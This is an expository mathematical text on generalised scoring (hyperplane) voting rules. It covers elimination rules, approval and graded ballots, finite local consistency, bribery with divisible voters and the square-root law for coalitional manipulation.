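Under Bucklin voting, the winner can change where two candidates' counts tie or where one candidate's count is exactly half the voters. Mossel and colleagues list only the hyperplanes for ties, which leaves out part of the boundary. Suppose 51 of 100 voters have a>b>c, 40 have b>c>a and 9 have c>b>a. Candidate a wins on first places. If two of the 51 switch to b>a>c, a has only 49 first places, so second places are added and b wins with 100 votes to a's 51. No two candidates have equal counts at any point during this change.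 Bucklin voting is still a hyperplane rule, because the number of hyperplanes remains finite when the missing ones are added.

### Elimination in rounds

Instant-runoff voting removes the candidate with the fewest first places, transfers those ballots to the next remaining candidate on each, and repeats this until one candidate is left. To express it with fixed scores, we count in advance for every round that could happen. There is one component for each combination of a surviving candidate and a set of candidates already out, and a ballot adds 1 if that candidate is its highest survivor. Each of the m candidates can appear with any subset of the other m − 1, so there are m·2^(m−1) components, or 12 for three candidates. In the nine-voter election they have these totals:

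| Already out | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| a | – | 7 | 2 |
| b | 4 | – | 5 |
| c | 4 | 5 | – |
| b and c | 9 | – | – |
| a and c | – | 9 | – |
| a and b | – | – | 9 |

The decision function starts in the first row, where c has the lowest total, then moves to the row where c has been eliminated and b beats a by 5 to 4. The last three rows always equal n and can be omitted, which leaves the nine components of the earlier runoff example. Ten candidates require 5,120 components, but counting the votes is still easy because a count uses at most nine of the possible rounds.

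The same construction works for any rule that eliminates candidates in rounds, as long as a rule from the class chooses who leaves in each round. Deleting a candidate turns each full ranking into a shorter one. If a is deleted, for example, the share of voters with the ranking b>c is h(abc) + h(bac) + h(bca). Every share in a later round is therefore a sum of original shares, so every hyperplane for that round corresponds to a hyperplane in the original space. There are finitely many sets of survivors, each with finitely many hyperplanes. If we draw all these hyperplanes, all points in the same region lead to the same sequence of eliminations and the same winner.

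The argument also covers rules that remove several candidates at once. The contingent vote keeps the two candidates with the most first places and holds a majority vote between them, so m first-place counts and m(m − 1) pairwise counts are enough to determine the winner. Rules that switch between methods are also in the class. Black's rule, for example, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, so it combines the components of both methods.

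Xia's 2021 paper studies rules that apply a positional scoring rule in each round and drop the candidate with the lowest score. Baldwin's rule uses Borda scores. In the nine-voter election it first drops c, who has 7 points, and b then beats a. Coombs' rule uses veto, so it drops the candidate with the most last places. Candidate a has five last places, c has four and b has none, so the rule drops a, and b then beats c by 7 to 2. Nanson's method drops every candidate whose Borda score is no higher than the average. The average here is 9, so it drops a and c in the same round. With r candidates left, the average Borda score is always n(r − 1)/2, so a component with a constant score per ballot can represent it.

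In some versions of these rules, a candidate with more than half the first places wins at once. This makes no difference to instant-runoff voting, where such a candidate can never come last, but it can matter for Coombs' rule. If 26 voters have a>b>c, 25 have a>c>b and 49 have b>c>a, then a has a majority of first places and the most last places. Coombs' rule with the early stop elects a, while the version without it eliminates a in the first round. Like Bucklin voting, Coombs' rule with the early stop needs a component for the threshold n/2.

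### Approval ballots and grades

The original definition takes rankings as votes, so it doesn't cover approval voting, in which each voter marks one or more candidates and the candidate with the most marks wins. But the construction relies only on there being finitely many possible rankings. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) allows any finite set of ballots and defines a profile as the number of voters who cast each one. Dividing these counts by n gives a histogram, and both definitions and the proof that they agree carry over, with the number of possible ballots in place of m!.

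For m candidates there are 2^m − 1 approval ballots with at least one mark. Three candidates have seven ballots, so histogram space has six dimensions. The ballot {a, b} has the score vector (1, 1, 0). Candidates a and b tie on the hyperplane

h({a}) + h({a, c}) = h({b}) + h({b, c}),

because all other ballots treat them equally. A variant called satisfaction approval voting divides one point equally among the candidates on a ballot. The ballot {a, b} then has the score vector (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the shares of {a, c} and {b, c} enter the equation with weight 1/2.

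A ranking doesn't determine an approval ballot, even if every voter who approves a candidate also approves everyone they like more. In the nine-voter election, a wins if all voters approve only their favourite, and b wins if all approve their top two. If the three b>c>a voters approve b and c and everyone else approves only a favourite, c wins with five approvals to a's four and b's three. So although approval voting is a hyperplane rule on the space of approval ballots, it can't be represented as a rule on rankings.

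Graded ballots work the same way if the number of grades is finite. With six possible grades and three candidates, there are 6³ = 216 ballots. Score voting adds up each candidate's grades, so it needs one component per candidate. A rule that elects the candidate with the highest median grade needs one component for each candidate and each grade above the lowest, which counts the voters who gave that candidate at least that grade. A constant component again supplies n/2.

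If a grade can be any real number from 0 to 1, there are infinitely many possible ballots. A finite list of shares can't describe an election, and Kemperman's theorem doesn't apply because it requires a finite-dimensional space. Some probability results don't apply either, such as those of Mossel and colleagues, who assume that every possible vote has at least some fixed positive probability. This is impossible with infinitely many votes.

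Score voting can still be described in terms of scores because it has only m totals to compare, but the highest-median rule can't be described even in this way. If a description with k components existed, it would also work when voters used only G of the grades, and the rule would then have at most k(k − 1)/2 hyperplanes. But with G grades, the rule's boundary includes parts of at least G − 1 hyperplanes, one for each point where a's median moves up a grade, and this exceeds k(k − 1)/2 when G is large enough. Rounding the grades makes a description possible, but the space becomes very large. With three candidates, grades in whole percentage points give 101³ = 1,030,301 ballots.

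### Breaking ties

A rule stays in the class if its tie-breaking method depends only on the histogram's signature, to which we can add hyperplanes if needed. For example, we could break plurality ties by Borda score, adding the Borda totals as extra components, or choose the tied candidate who stands highest in the most common ranking, adding a component for each ranking. A fixed order of the candidates can settle any remaining ties. A lottery doesn't fit, because its result isn't a function of the votes, but the rule can return the tied candidates and leave the draw as a separate step.

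Elimination rules can have ties in any round. Suppose four voters have a>b>c, three have b>c>a and three have c>a>b. Under instant-runoff voting, b and c tie for last place. If c leaves, a beats b by 7 to 3, and if b leaves, c beats a by 6 to 4. Dropping the alphabetically later candidate elects a. Xia instead uses parallel-universes tie-breaking, which follows every possible elimination and returns every candidate who wins in at least one case, here a and c. The order of the totals determines which eliminations are possible, so instant-runoff voting stays in the class with either method.

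Methods that use the number of voters generally fall outside the class, but Mossel and colleagues show that their results on small coalitions still hold for many of them. They define an "almost" hyperplane rule as one that agrees with a hyperplane rule except within a distance of the boundary that shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. Within that distance, the outcome can follow any method. For example, a rule might keep an incumbent in office unless the only challenger leads by more than ten votes. This rule isn't homogeneous, because copying every ballot turns a lead of six into a lead of twelve and changes the winner. It is still an almost hyperplane rule, because ten votes as a share of the electorate is 10/n, which shrinks faster than 1/√n.

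### Is Copeland's rule a member?

Hadjibeyli and Wilson call Copeland's rule a "notable exception" among the rules that social choice theorists have studied, while Mossel and colleagues and Xia's 2014 paper list it as a member of the class. They disagree because they treat ties differently. Hadjibeyli and Wilson require a well-defined winner everywhere off the hyperplanes, and Copeland's rule fails this condition because it produces ties in majority cycles.

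Mossel and colleagues first choose a winner for each tied region, and Xia breaks ties using a fixed order of the candidates. Flanigan and colleagues instead keep the ties and class the rule as non-decisive, so it fails resolvability in their analysis.

Hadjibeyli and Wilson object that filling in a winner stretches the definition too far, because one could do the same for any indecisive rule. They are right that one then can't infer much from membership about how often the original rule reaches a decision. For example, a rule that always declares all candidates tied becomes, with alphabetical tie-breaking, the rule that always elects a, which is a generalised scoring rule. But decisiveness is separate from the shape of the regions. Copeland has finitely many regions, all with flat boundaries, so arguments that use only these facts apply to it. The term "non-decisive hyperplane rule" covers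 both Copeland's indecisiveness and the shape of its regions.

The regions where Copeland's rule ties are too large to ignore. With three or four candidates and no tied contests, the rule gives a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner. For four candidates, the six contests give six points in total. If nobody wins all three of their contests, the scores must be 2, 2, 2 and 0 or 2, 2, 1 and 1, and both have a tie at the top. With five candidates, one can win alone without beating every rival, for example with scores of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. If each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings of three candidates, about 8.8 per cent of large elections have a majority cycle, and Copeland's rule ties in all of them. In the same setting, the probability of a plurality tie goes to zero as the number of voters grows.

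In these regions, the tie-breaking method is a substantial part of the rule. A method that uses only who beats whom can't be neutral when three candidates form a cycle. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a leaves the cycle unchanged, so the method must elect the same candidate as before, but neutrality requires the winner to change with the names. Comparing the sizes of the majorities avoids this conflict unless the sizes are equal, and it can produce a different winner than a fixed order does. In the 100-voter cycle, alphabetical order elects a, but choosing the candidate with the largest majority elects b, who beats c by 75 to 25.

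With three candidates, Slater's rule also ties in every majority cycle, because three rankings each agree with two of the three majorities. The highest-median rule, which uses grades, has the same problem because two candidates can share the highest median over a full-dimensional part of the space.

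## What characterises the class and which rules fall outside it

We can prove that a rule belongs to the class by finding scores for it, but failing to find them doesn't prove that it lies outside, because a different choice of components might have worked. To prove that a rule lies outside, we need a property that every member has and the rule lacks. Xia and Conitzer (2009), in *Finite Local Consistency Characterizes Generalized Scoring Rules*, identified such a property and proved that every anonymous rule with it is a member. Finite local consistency is a weaker version of consistency, an older axiom about merging electorates.

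### Merging two electorates

A single-winner rule is consistent if any candidate who wins in two separate electorates also wins when the electorates are merged. A rule that can return ties is consistent if, whenever two electorates have at least one winner in common, the merged electorate elects exactly the common winners. For example, if one of a city's two districts elects a and b, and the other elects only a, then the city as a whole must elect only a.

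Positional scoring rules are consistent. If a has at least as many points as b in each district, a also has at least as many in the city, and the two can tie in the city only if they tie in both districts. Instant-runoff voting is not consistent, as this example shows:

| Ranking | North | South | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| a>b>c | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| b>a>c | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| c>a>b | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Candidate a wins in both the north and the south, beating b by 7 to 6 in the north after c is eliminated, and c by 7 to 6 in the south after b is eliminated. In the whole city, a has the fewest first places and is eliminated first, and b then beats c by 17 to 9.

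H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that a voting rule that can return ties is a positional scoring rule exactly when it is anonymous, neutral and consistent and meets one further condition: if one electorate elects only a, then adding enough copies of it to any other electorate must make a the sole winner. Without the further condition, the theorem also allows rules that break ties under one set of weights by using another set, such as plurality with ties broken by Borda score. The weights can come in any order, so a rule that rewards last places also qualifies.

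Geometry makes the theorem plausible. Merging two electorates gives a point on the line between their histograms, so under a consistent rule the set of histograms where candidate a wins is convex. A hyperplane separates two convex sets that don't overlap, and finding which side of it a histogram lies on means comparing two weighted sums of votes. Neutrality then requires the weights to depend only on a candidate's position on the ballot.

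Myerson's *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption* shows that the argument doesn't need ranked ballots. He assumes neutrality, consistency and the outvoting condition, calling the last two reinforcement and overwhelming majorities, and derives a rule that adds up the points from each ballot. This version also covers approval voting.

In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) use Young's theorem to find which rule gives voters the highest expected welfare among rules that use only their rankings. They assume that voters' utilities are drawn independently from one distribution that treats all candidates alike. If welfare is average utility, a candidate's expected welfare is a sum with one term per voter, which depends only on where that voter ranks the candidate. The best rule is therefore a positional scoring rule whose weight for place k is the expected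 utility of a voter's kth choice. With three candidates and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weights are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These are evenly spaced, so the rule is the Borda count. For a wider family of welfare measures, including the product of the voters' utilities, Armstrong and Mattei prove that some positional scoring rule is optimal in the limit of large electorates.

### Consistency in finitely many parts

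Instant-runoff voting is inconsistent in general, but it is consistent when we merge only electorates with the same order of elimination. In the example, a wins in the north after c is eliminated first, and in the south after b is eliminated first. If c had been eliminated first in both districts, c would also have had the fewest first places in the city, and a would have beaten b there as well.

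Finite local consistency generalises this observation. A rule is locally consistent on a set of profiles if, whenever two profiles in the set have the same winner, merging them gives a profile that is also in the set and has that winner. For a fixed number of candidates, a rule is finitely locally consistent if we can divide the profiles of all sizes into finitely many parts so that the rule is locally consistent on each one.

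The condition applies only to pairs of profiles with the same winner, so profiles with different winners can share a part. Instant-runoff voting with three candidates therefore needs only two parts. For each winner, the other two candidates can be eliminated in two orders, and we can put the profiles that produce one order in the first part and those that produce the other order in the second.

A single-winner rule is a generalised scoring rule if and only if it is anonymous and finitely locally consistent. The rule need not be neutral. A two-thirds majority rule, for example, satisfies finite local consistency with only one part, because merging two electorates in which alternative a has at least two thirds of the votes gives another such electorate, and the same holds for electorates in which a falls short.

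The number of parts can grow with the number of candidates, but it must be finite for each number of candidates. Without this requirement, any anonymous and homogeneous rule would satisfy the condition, because each histogram could be its own part and merging two electorates with the same shares leaves the shares unchanged.

### How the proof finds the scores

One direction of the characterisation has a short proof. Given a generalised scoring rule, two profiles belong to the same part if the components of their total score vectors are in the same order. Merging two such profiles keeps the order, so the winner stays the same. The number of parts is at most the number of possible orderings of the components, including ties.

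In the other direction, we start with an anonymous rule and t parts and construct scores. Xia and Conitzer represent each profile as a list of m! whole numbers, which count the voters who hold each ranking. Local consistency implies homogeneity, because merging a profile with itself any number of times keeps it in the same part with the same winner. We can therefore extend the rule from whole numbers to all non-negative rational numbers by multiplying each list by a common denominator.

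Next, we split each part by winner, which gives at most tm sets. Local consistency makes each set a convex cone over the rational numbers, like the groups of elections in Kemperman's theorem. No two cones overlap except at the origin, since each profile is in one part and has one winner.

The main step is to show that at most d hyperplanes through the origin are needed to tell two such cones apart in d-dimensional space. The proof is by induction on the dimension. Suppose first that both cones have the full dimension of the space. If their interiors overlapped once we filled in the irrational points, there would be a rational point inside both. By a lemma of Young's, filling in a convex set of rational points adds no new rational points, so this point would belong to both original cones, which is impossible. A hyperplane must therefore separate the interiors. Any point off this hyperplane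 is on one cone's side and cannot belong to the other. The remaining points lie on the hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer, and we repeat the argument there.

If one of the cones is flat, we can usually choose a hyperplane that contains it but not all of the other cone. A point off this hyperplane cannot belong to the flat cone, so again we only have to deal with the points on the hyperplane. (If both cones lie in the same smaller space, we can work in that space from the start.) Each step reduces the dimension by at least one, so the process ends after at most d steps.

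Plurality with ties broken by Borda score shows why one hyperplane may not be enough. The hyperplane where a and b have the same number of first places separates most of a's wins from most of b's. Both candidates still win at some points on that hyperplane, and we need a second hyperplane, where their Borda scores are equal, to separate those points.

The scores are constructed as in the proof that hyperplane rules have scores, with one component for each hyperplane and an extra one that is always zero. The signs of the totals rule out every cone with the wrong winner, so the decision function can return the correct winner.

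We can also count the components. Only cones with different winners have to be separated, which leaves at most t²m(m − 1)/2 pairs, each with at most m! hyperplanes. The rule therefore has a description of order at most

(t²m(m − 1)/2) × m! + 1.

Xia and Conitzer give a smaller bound, with t(t − 1)/2 in place of t², but it undercounts the pairs. When t = 1, as for plurality, their bound gives order one. A rule of order one always elects the same candidate, whereas plurality can elect any of them. The corrected bound for plurality with three candidates is 19 components, although three are enough.

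### Rules that are not homogeneous

Because finite local consistency implies homogeneity, any rule whose winner can change when we copy the electorate is outside the class, however many parts we allow. Dodgson's rule is the best-known example. Suppose twelve voters rank four candidates as follows:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| a>b>c>d | 2 |
| a>d>b>c | 1 |
| b>c>a>d | 2 |
| c>a>b>d | 2 |
| d>a>b>c | 1 |
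| d>b>c>a | 2 |
| d>c>a>b | 2 |

Candidate a beats b and d but loses to c by 4 to 8. Candidate a needs seven votes to win that contest, and all eight voters who prefer c rank c immediately above a, so three swaps are enough. Candidate d loses to a by 5 to 7 and ties with b and c, so d needs two more votes against a and one more against each of the others, or four swaps in total. Candidates b and c also need four swaps each, so a wins.

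If there are k copies of every ballot, candidate a needs 2k votes to draw level with c and one more to win, so a needs 2k + 1 swaps. Candidate d needs k votes to draw level with a and then one extra vote in each of three contests, or k + 3 swaps. Candidates b and c need 2k + 2 each. With two copies, a and d tie at five swaps, and with three copies, d wins by six swaps to seven. Turning a tie into a win takes one swap whatever the size of the electorate, so the effect of that extra swap becomes negligible as the electorate grows.

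We can remove this effect by allowing fractional swaps and counting a tie as enough. This gives a homogeneous variant of Dodgson's rule, proposed by Peter Fishburn in 1977, which elects d in the example for every k. The variant belongs to the class, at least with a suitable tie-breaking rule. The number of swaps a candidate needs, including fractions, is now the optimal value of a linear program whose constraint bounds depend linearly on the vote shares. It is therefore a piecewise linear function of those shares with finitely many pieces, so comparing the candidates requires only finitely many hyperplanes.

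Young's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest voters removed to become the Condorcet winner. Koutecký and colleagues list both it and Dodgson's rule as non-homogeneous. The number of voters removed must again be whole, so a larger electorate can allow removals in proportions that a smaller one doesn't.

A rule that replaces the incumbent only if the challenger leads by at least two votes is outside the class for the same reason as the earlier rule that requires a ten-vote lead. The required lead stays the same when we copy the ballots, whereas Bucklin voting's threshold of n/2 grows with the electorate.

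Parity rules are much more erratic. Suppose a wins if an odd number of voters rank a first, and b wins otherwise. If one voter ranks a first and another ranks b first, a wins, but doubling this electorate makes b win. Both electorates have the same histogram, so we can't draw this rule in histogram space. The remainder-based rule that Mossel and colleagues use as a counterexample is of the same kind.

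### Homogeneous rules outside the class

A rule can be homogeneous and still fall outside the class. A parity rule for two candidates becomes homogeneous if we write a's vote share as a fraction in lowest terms and elect a when the numerator is odd, because copying the ballots doesn't change the fraction. With two candidates, each cone in the proof corresponds to an interval of vote shares or a single point. But between any two different shares there are fractions with odd numerators and fractions with even ones, so every point of the space is on this rule's boundary, and no finite number of intervals and points can separate a's wins from b's.

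A rule can also fall outside the class when its boundary is smooth. For example, let p_a, p_b and p_c be the shares of first places, and consider the rule that elects a if p_a·p_b is greater than p_c², and c otherwise. This rule is artificial, but it is anonymous and homogeneous, and its boundary in the triangle of first-place shares is a curve.

The rule isn't finitely locally consistent. For each positive whole number k, there is an electorate in which k² voters put a first, one puts b first and k put c first. The product of the first-place counts for a and b equals the square of the count for c, so c wins. If we merge the electorates for two different numbers k and l, the product is 2(k² + l²) and the square is (k + l)². The product is larger by (k − l)², so a wins. For example, merging first-place counts of 1, 1 and 1 with counts of 4, 1 and 2 gives 5, 2 and 3, and 5 × 2 is greater than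 3². No two of these electorates can therefore be in the same part, and because there are infinitely many of them, finitely many parts aren't enough.

Curved boundaries can also arise in rules with a clearer rationale, such as those that elect the winner of the nearest election in which the voters agree. Hadjibeyli and Wilson note that the points equally far from two given points are guaranteed to form a hyperplane only under Euclidean distance. Other distances can give curves.

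### How much does membership tell us?

The class is so large that membership arguably reveals little about a rule. It contains rules that elect the least popular candidate and rules that ignore the votes. For a fixed number of voters n, it even contains every anonymous single-winner rule, because n voters can produce only finitely many histograms, and we can isolate each one with hyperplanes on which the share of some ranking equals 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. For example, a parity rule agrees with some hyperplane rule in every election with exactly nine voters.

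The objection is correct about small electorates and about quality, since membership is no reason to adopt a rule. But the definition requires the same finite set of hyperplanes to work for electorates of every size. The nine-voter parity rule needs more hyperplanes as we add voters, while plurality with three candidates always uses three. As the electorate grows, the possible histograms fill the space more densely, and one ballot moves most of them by much less than their distance from a fixed set of hyperplanes. This is why the results that use the class are mostly about large electorates. These results can still be weak for a rule with very many hyperplanes. For example, the number of hyperplanes is a factor in the bound by Mossel and colleagues on a small coalition's chance of changing the result.

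Xia and Conitzer proved in 2008 that small coalitions rarely matter under generalised scoring rules and larger ones usually do, which was bad news for researchers who hoped to find rules that are hard to manipulate in practice. Their paper left open whether some natural rule might avoid the problem. The 2009 theorem implies that any such rule must treat voters differently or violate finite local consistency.

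The survey *Generalized scoring rules* (2013) makes a broader case for the class and describes finite local consistency, the new axiom, as a way to reconcile the Borda and Condorcet approaches. Consistency favours the Borda side because instant-runoff voting and the standard Condorcet rules fail it, whereas the main rules on both sides satisfy finite local consistency. The reconciliation is limited to a common mathematical framework and doesn't settle which candidate should win when the two sides' rules disagree.

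The scores also let a polling station report the sum of its score vectors instead of its ballots, and the central office can add up these sums to find the winner. An organisation that collects votes gradually can stop as soon as the remaining votes cannot change any relevant comparison. For example, if 70 of 100 plurality votes have been counted, a lead of 31 over every rival settles the result. Both uses become harder as the order of the rule increases. With ten candidates, a polling station's report has 10 numbers under the Borda count but 5,120 in the earlier description of instant-runoff voting.

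### Counting the pieces

A rule's degree of consistency is the smallest possible number of parts. A consistent rule has degree 1, and a higher degree means the rule is further from consistent. Since profiles with different winners can share a part, the degree is also the largest number of convex pieces needed for the profiles that any one candidate wins.

Xia and Conitzer prove the following bounds for m candidates. In the row for Copeland's rule, q is (m − 1)/2 rounded down, and C(2q, q) is the number of ways to choose q things from 2q.

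| Rule | Lower bound | Upper bound | With ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional scoring | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bucklin | m/2, rounded down | m/2, rounded down, plus 1 | 5 or 6 |
| Instant-runoff | (m − 1)! | (m − 1)! | 362,880 |
| Maximin | (m − 3)^(m−1) | (m − 1)^(m−1) | about 40 million to 387 million |
| Copeland | (C(2q, q)/2^q)^m | 3^(m(m−1)/2) | about 2.6 million to 3 × 10²¹ |
| Ranked pairs | (m − 2)! | (m(m − 1))! × 2^(m²−m−1) | 40,320 to about 10¹⁶⁵ |

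An upper bound comes from dividing the profiles in which a candidate wins into groups, so that combining profiles from the same group leaves that candidate the winner. For instant-runoff voting, each group contains the profiles in which the other m − 1 candidates are eliminated in the same order. For Copeland's rule, each group contains the profiles with the same pairwise results, including ties.

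Under maximin, suppose candidate a wins in two electorates and each losing candidate does worst against the same rival in both. When the electorates are merged, each loser's score is at most the sum of its two earlier scores. Candidate a's score is at least the sum of its two earlier scores, even if a's worst opponent differs between the electorates, so a still wins. It is therefore enough to record the worst opponent of each of the m − 1 losers, and each has m − 1 possible worst opponents.

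For a lower bound, we look for a collection of electorates that all elect the same candidate, but in which merging any two elects someone else. No two of them can share a part. The electorates used for the curved rule above are an infinite collection of this kind. Here is a pair for Bucklin voting with four candidates and sixteen voters in each electorate:

- In one electorate, nine voters rank a first and b second, and seven rank b first and a last. Candidate a has a majority of first places and wins.
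- In the other, nine voters rank a second and b third, and seven rank b second and a last. Candidates c and d have eight first places each, exactly half, so the count moves on to second places. Candidate a then has nine votes, c and d still have eight each, and b has seven, so a wins again.

In the merged electorate, no candidate has more than 16 of the 32 first places. With second places included, b has 23 votes and a has 18, so b wins. The degree is therefore at least two.

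Some of the bounds are much tighter than others. The value for instant-runoff voting is exact, and the two bounds for maximin differ by a factor that approaches e² (about 7.4) as the number of candidates grows. The upper bound for ranked pairs is very loose. With three candidates it gives 23,040 parts, but the six head-to-head counts have at most 147 possible orders because the two counts in each contest add up to n.

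The degree also limits how short a rule's description can be. A rule of order k has at most as many parts as there are ways to order k components with ties, so a high degree requires a high order. Seven components have 47,293 orderings and eight have 545,835, so instant-runoff voting with ten candidates needs at least eight components. This limit is weak, since the known description uses 5,120.

### Bribery when voters are divisible

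The number of pieces also affects computation, as Koutecký and colleagues show in their August 2026 study of bribery. They model the electorate as a continuum, described by the quantity of voters of each type. A type consists of a ranking and a list of prices for changing it to other rankings. The briber can buy any fraction of a type and wants the cheapest way to make a favoured candidate win, alone or in a tie.

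If the electorates in which the favoured candidate wins form a single convex region with flat sides, finding the cheapest bribe is a linear program. Its variables are the quantities of voters moved from each type to each new ranking. The quantities for each type must add up to its size, and the new electorate must be in the winning region. If there are several convex regions, we can solve one program for each and choose the cheapest bribe, which works well if there aren't too many regions.

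The paper therefore defines a narrower class of rules, those with "succinct polyhedral winner regions". Under such a rule, each candidate's winning set is a union of polyhedra, which are convex regions given by linear inequalities. The number of polyhedra and the number of inequalities for each may grow only polynomially with m, the number of candidates. It must also be possible to write down the inequalities quickly for any given set of rankings. Positional scoring rules qualify with one polyhedron and m − 1 inequalities, one for each rival.

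Bucklin voting qualifies, with one polyhedron for each level of the count, if exactly half the voters count as a majority. Candidate a then wins at level ℓ if at least half the voters rank a in their top ℓ places, no candidate has more than half at an earlier level, and no candidate has more support than a at level ℓ. The usual rule requires strictly more than half, and then there may be no cheapest bribe. Suppose half the voters have a>b>c, the other half have c>b>a, and the briber pays one unit per voter for each place a moves up. Moving a to the top for any tiny fraction ε of the electorate costs 2ε and gives that candidate a majority of first places. A smaller positive ε always works too and costs less, but paying nothing isn't enough. Counting exactly half as a majority removes this problem and changes the rule only where a candidate's support equals the threshold.

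Copeland's rule doesn't qualify, and the proof again uses electorates that we cannot merge. Take an even number m of candidates, with a as the favoured one. Let each of the other m − 1 candidates beat exactly half of its rivals within this group, always by a margin of 1. Choose any m/2 of them, and let a beat each of these by 1 and lose to each of the rest by 2. Candidate a and each candidate who beats a have m/2 wins, and nobody has more, so a is among the winners.

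When two such electorates with different choices are merged, candidate a still beats the candidates in both choices, but any candidate in only one of them now beats a by 2 − 1 = 1. Candidate a then has fewer than m/2 wins and loses, because some candidates who beat a have m/2. Each possible choice therefore needs its own convex piece. The number of choices grows exponentially, from 126 with ten candidates to 92,378 with twenty. The 2009 lower bound for ten candidates is far higher, but it applies to a version of the rule that breaks ties and always selects one winner. The 2009 results also suggest that instant-runoff voting, maximin and ranked pairs have too many pieces to qualify.

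For rules that qualify, Koutecký and colleagues prove that the cheapest bribe can be found in time polynomial in the number of candidates, the number of voter types, the number of rankings the briber can obtain, and the length of the input.

This covers several problems that are NP-hard with whole voters, including deleting voters under the Borda count or Bucklin voting, and bribery under the Borda count when every swap of neighbouring candidates costs the same. In the bribery problem, the briber only needs to move the favoured candidate up, so each type has at most m useful rankings.

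When a bribed voter will cast any ballot for a flat price, the program has a variable for each of the m! rankings, so the method needs an addition. For positional scoring rules, the algorithm avoids listing every ranking. It assigns a weight to each rival and repeatedly finds the ranking that most improves the current solution by placing the favoured candidate first and sorting the rivals below in increasing order of weight. The final solution uses at most τ + m − 1 combinations of type and new ranking, where τ is the number of types.

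Some problems stay hard even when voters can be divided. Bribery under the Borda count is still NP-hard if the price of a swap can depend on which two candidates trade places, even when only one type of voter accepts bribes. Finding the winner under Kemeny's rule also stays hard because the rule is homogeneous, meaning that its winner already depends only on the share of voters with each ranking. Copeland's rule has too many pieces for this method to work, but that doesn't prove that bribery under it is hard, and Koutecký and colleagues leave the question open.

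## How many voters it takes to change a result

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, shows that a single voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking under any single-winner rule that has at least three possible winners and doesn't always follow the same voter's ranking. In the nine-voter election, for example, a beats b under plurality by one first-place vote. If ties go to b, either of the two c>b>a voters can elect b, whom they prefer to a, by ranking b first.

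The theorem guarantees only that at least one such election exists. With 900 voters in the same proportions, no single voter can change the result. Condorcet wrote in 1785 that with a great many voters "each voter's influence is very small", and *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) starts from this remark. Several voters can have more influence through coalitional manipulation, in which they coordinate false ballots to elect someone they all prefer to the current winner. The theorem therefore raised the questions of how large a coalition must be and how often a coalition of a given size succeeds.

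### Distance to the boundary

Since k changed ballots move the histogram by at most 2k/n, k voters can change the outcome only if the histogram lies within that distance of the rule's boundary. Mossel and colleagues also show a near-converse, that some coalition of k voters can change the outcome if the histogram lies within (2k − m!)/n of the boundary. The m! term allows for rounding, because the shares in a real election are multiples of 1/n.

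Suppose each voter independently draws a ranking from the same distribution. The distance between the histogram and its average is then typically proportional to 1/√n. If the average lies on the boundary, as it does when no candidate has a built-in advantage, the election is also about 1/√n from the boundary. A coalition of k voters can move the histogram by up to 2k/n, so k must be of the order of √n to cover that distance.

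Under majority rule with two candidates, a and b, each of n voters might choose by tossing a fair coin. Then a's lead over b is a sum of n terms that are each +1 or −1, and its standard deviation is √n. Changing one ballot shifts the lead by two, so some coalition of t√n voters can flip the result if the lead is at most 2t√n in either direction. For large n, the probability of this is close to P(|Z| ≤ 2t), where Z is a standard normal variable.

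| t | Coalition among 10,000 voters | Coalition among 1,000,000 voters | Some coalition of this size can flip the result | A given coalition of this size can flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 500 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The last column is for a coalition chosen before anyone votes. About half its members will have voted for the loser, so only the other half can help by switching, and the coalition can shift the lead by only about t√n. The probability that it can change the result is then P(|Z| ≤ t). In both columns, the required share of the electorate shrinks as the electorate grows. For t = 1, it is 1% of 10,000 voters but 0.1% of a million.

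### The square-root law

In *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, Procaccia and Rosenschein proved a general version for positional scoring rules. If the coalition grows more slowly than √n, its probability of affecting the outcome goes to zero. For this part, voters must vote independently, with some minimum randomness in the difference between the points each voter gives to any two candidates, but they don't all need to have the same distribution.

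For coalitions that grow faster than √n but remain a vanishing share of the electorate, Procaccia and Rosenschein do assume a single distribution. Such a coalition can almost surely elect any candidate who ties for the highest expected score, but no other candidate. If each of a million voters chooses a with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, a's expected lead is 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. Flipping the result takes about 10,000 changed ballots, so a coalition of 1,000 has almost no chance.

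Xia and Conitzer extended the result to all generalised scoring rules in 2008. They considered coalitions of n^p voters out of n. If p is below 1/2, the probability that the coalition can change the outcome is at most a constant times n^(p−1/2). If p is between 1/2 and 1, the coalition can almost surely elect any candidate, provided that the distribution is balanced, which roughly means that every candidate wins at some histograms arbitrarily close to the average one. Among a million voters, the coalition has about 32 members when p = 1/4 and about 31,600 when p = 3/4.

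Mossel and colleagues then showed that only half of this law depends on the class. They fix the number of candidates and assume that votes are independent draws from one distribution that gives every ranking a probability of at least δ > 0. They also assume that each candidate wins with probability at least ε > 0 for every number of voters. Under these assumptions, a given coalition of t√n voters can elect any candidate with probability close to one if t is large enough, under any anonymous rule, whatever the shape of its winning sets.

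The proof considers the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for candidate a to win. Changing one ballot changes this number by at most one, so by McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on independent variables, it rarely differs from its average by more than a few multiples of √n. Since a wins with probability at least ε, the number is zero with at least that probability, so its average can't be much larger than √n. Because the rule is anonymous, it doesn't matter which voters change their ballots, and a large enough coalition almost certainly contains enough voters of each ranking to make the changes itself.

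The paper gives an explicit but very conservative value for t. With three candidates, uniformly random votes and a 95 per cent chance of success, the formula gives t of about 464, which means a coalition of 464,000 in an electorate of a million. The theorem establishes how the coalition must grow with the electorate, but the actual numbers are far smaller for ordinary rules.

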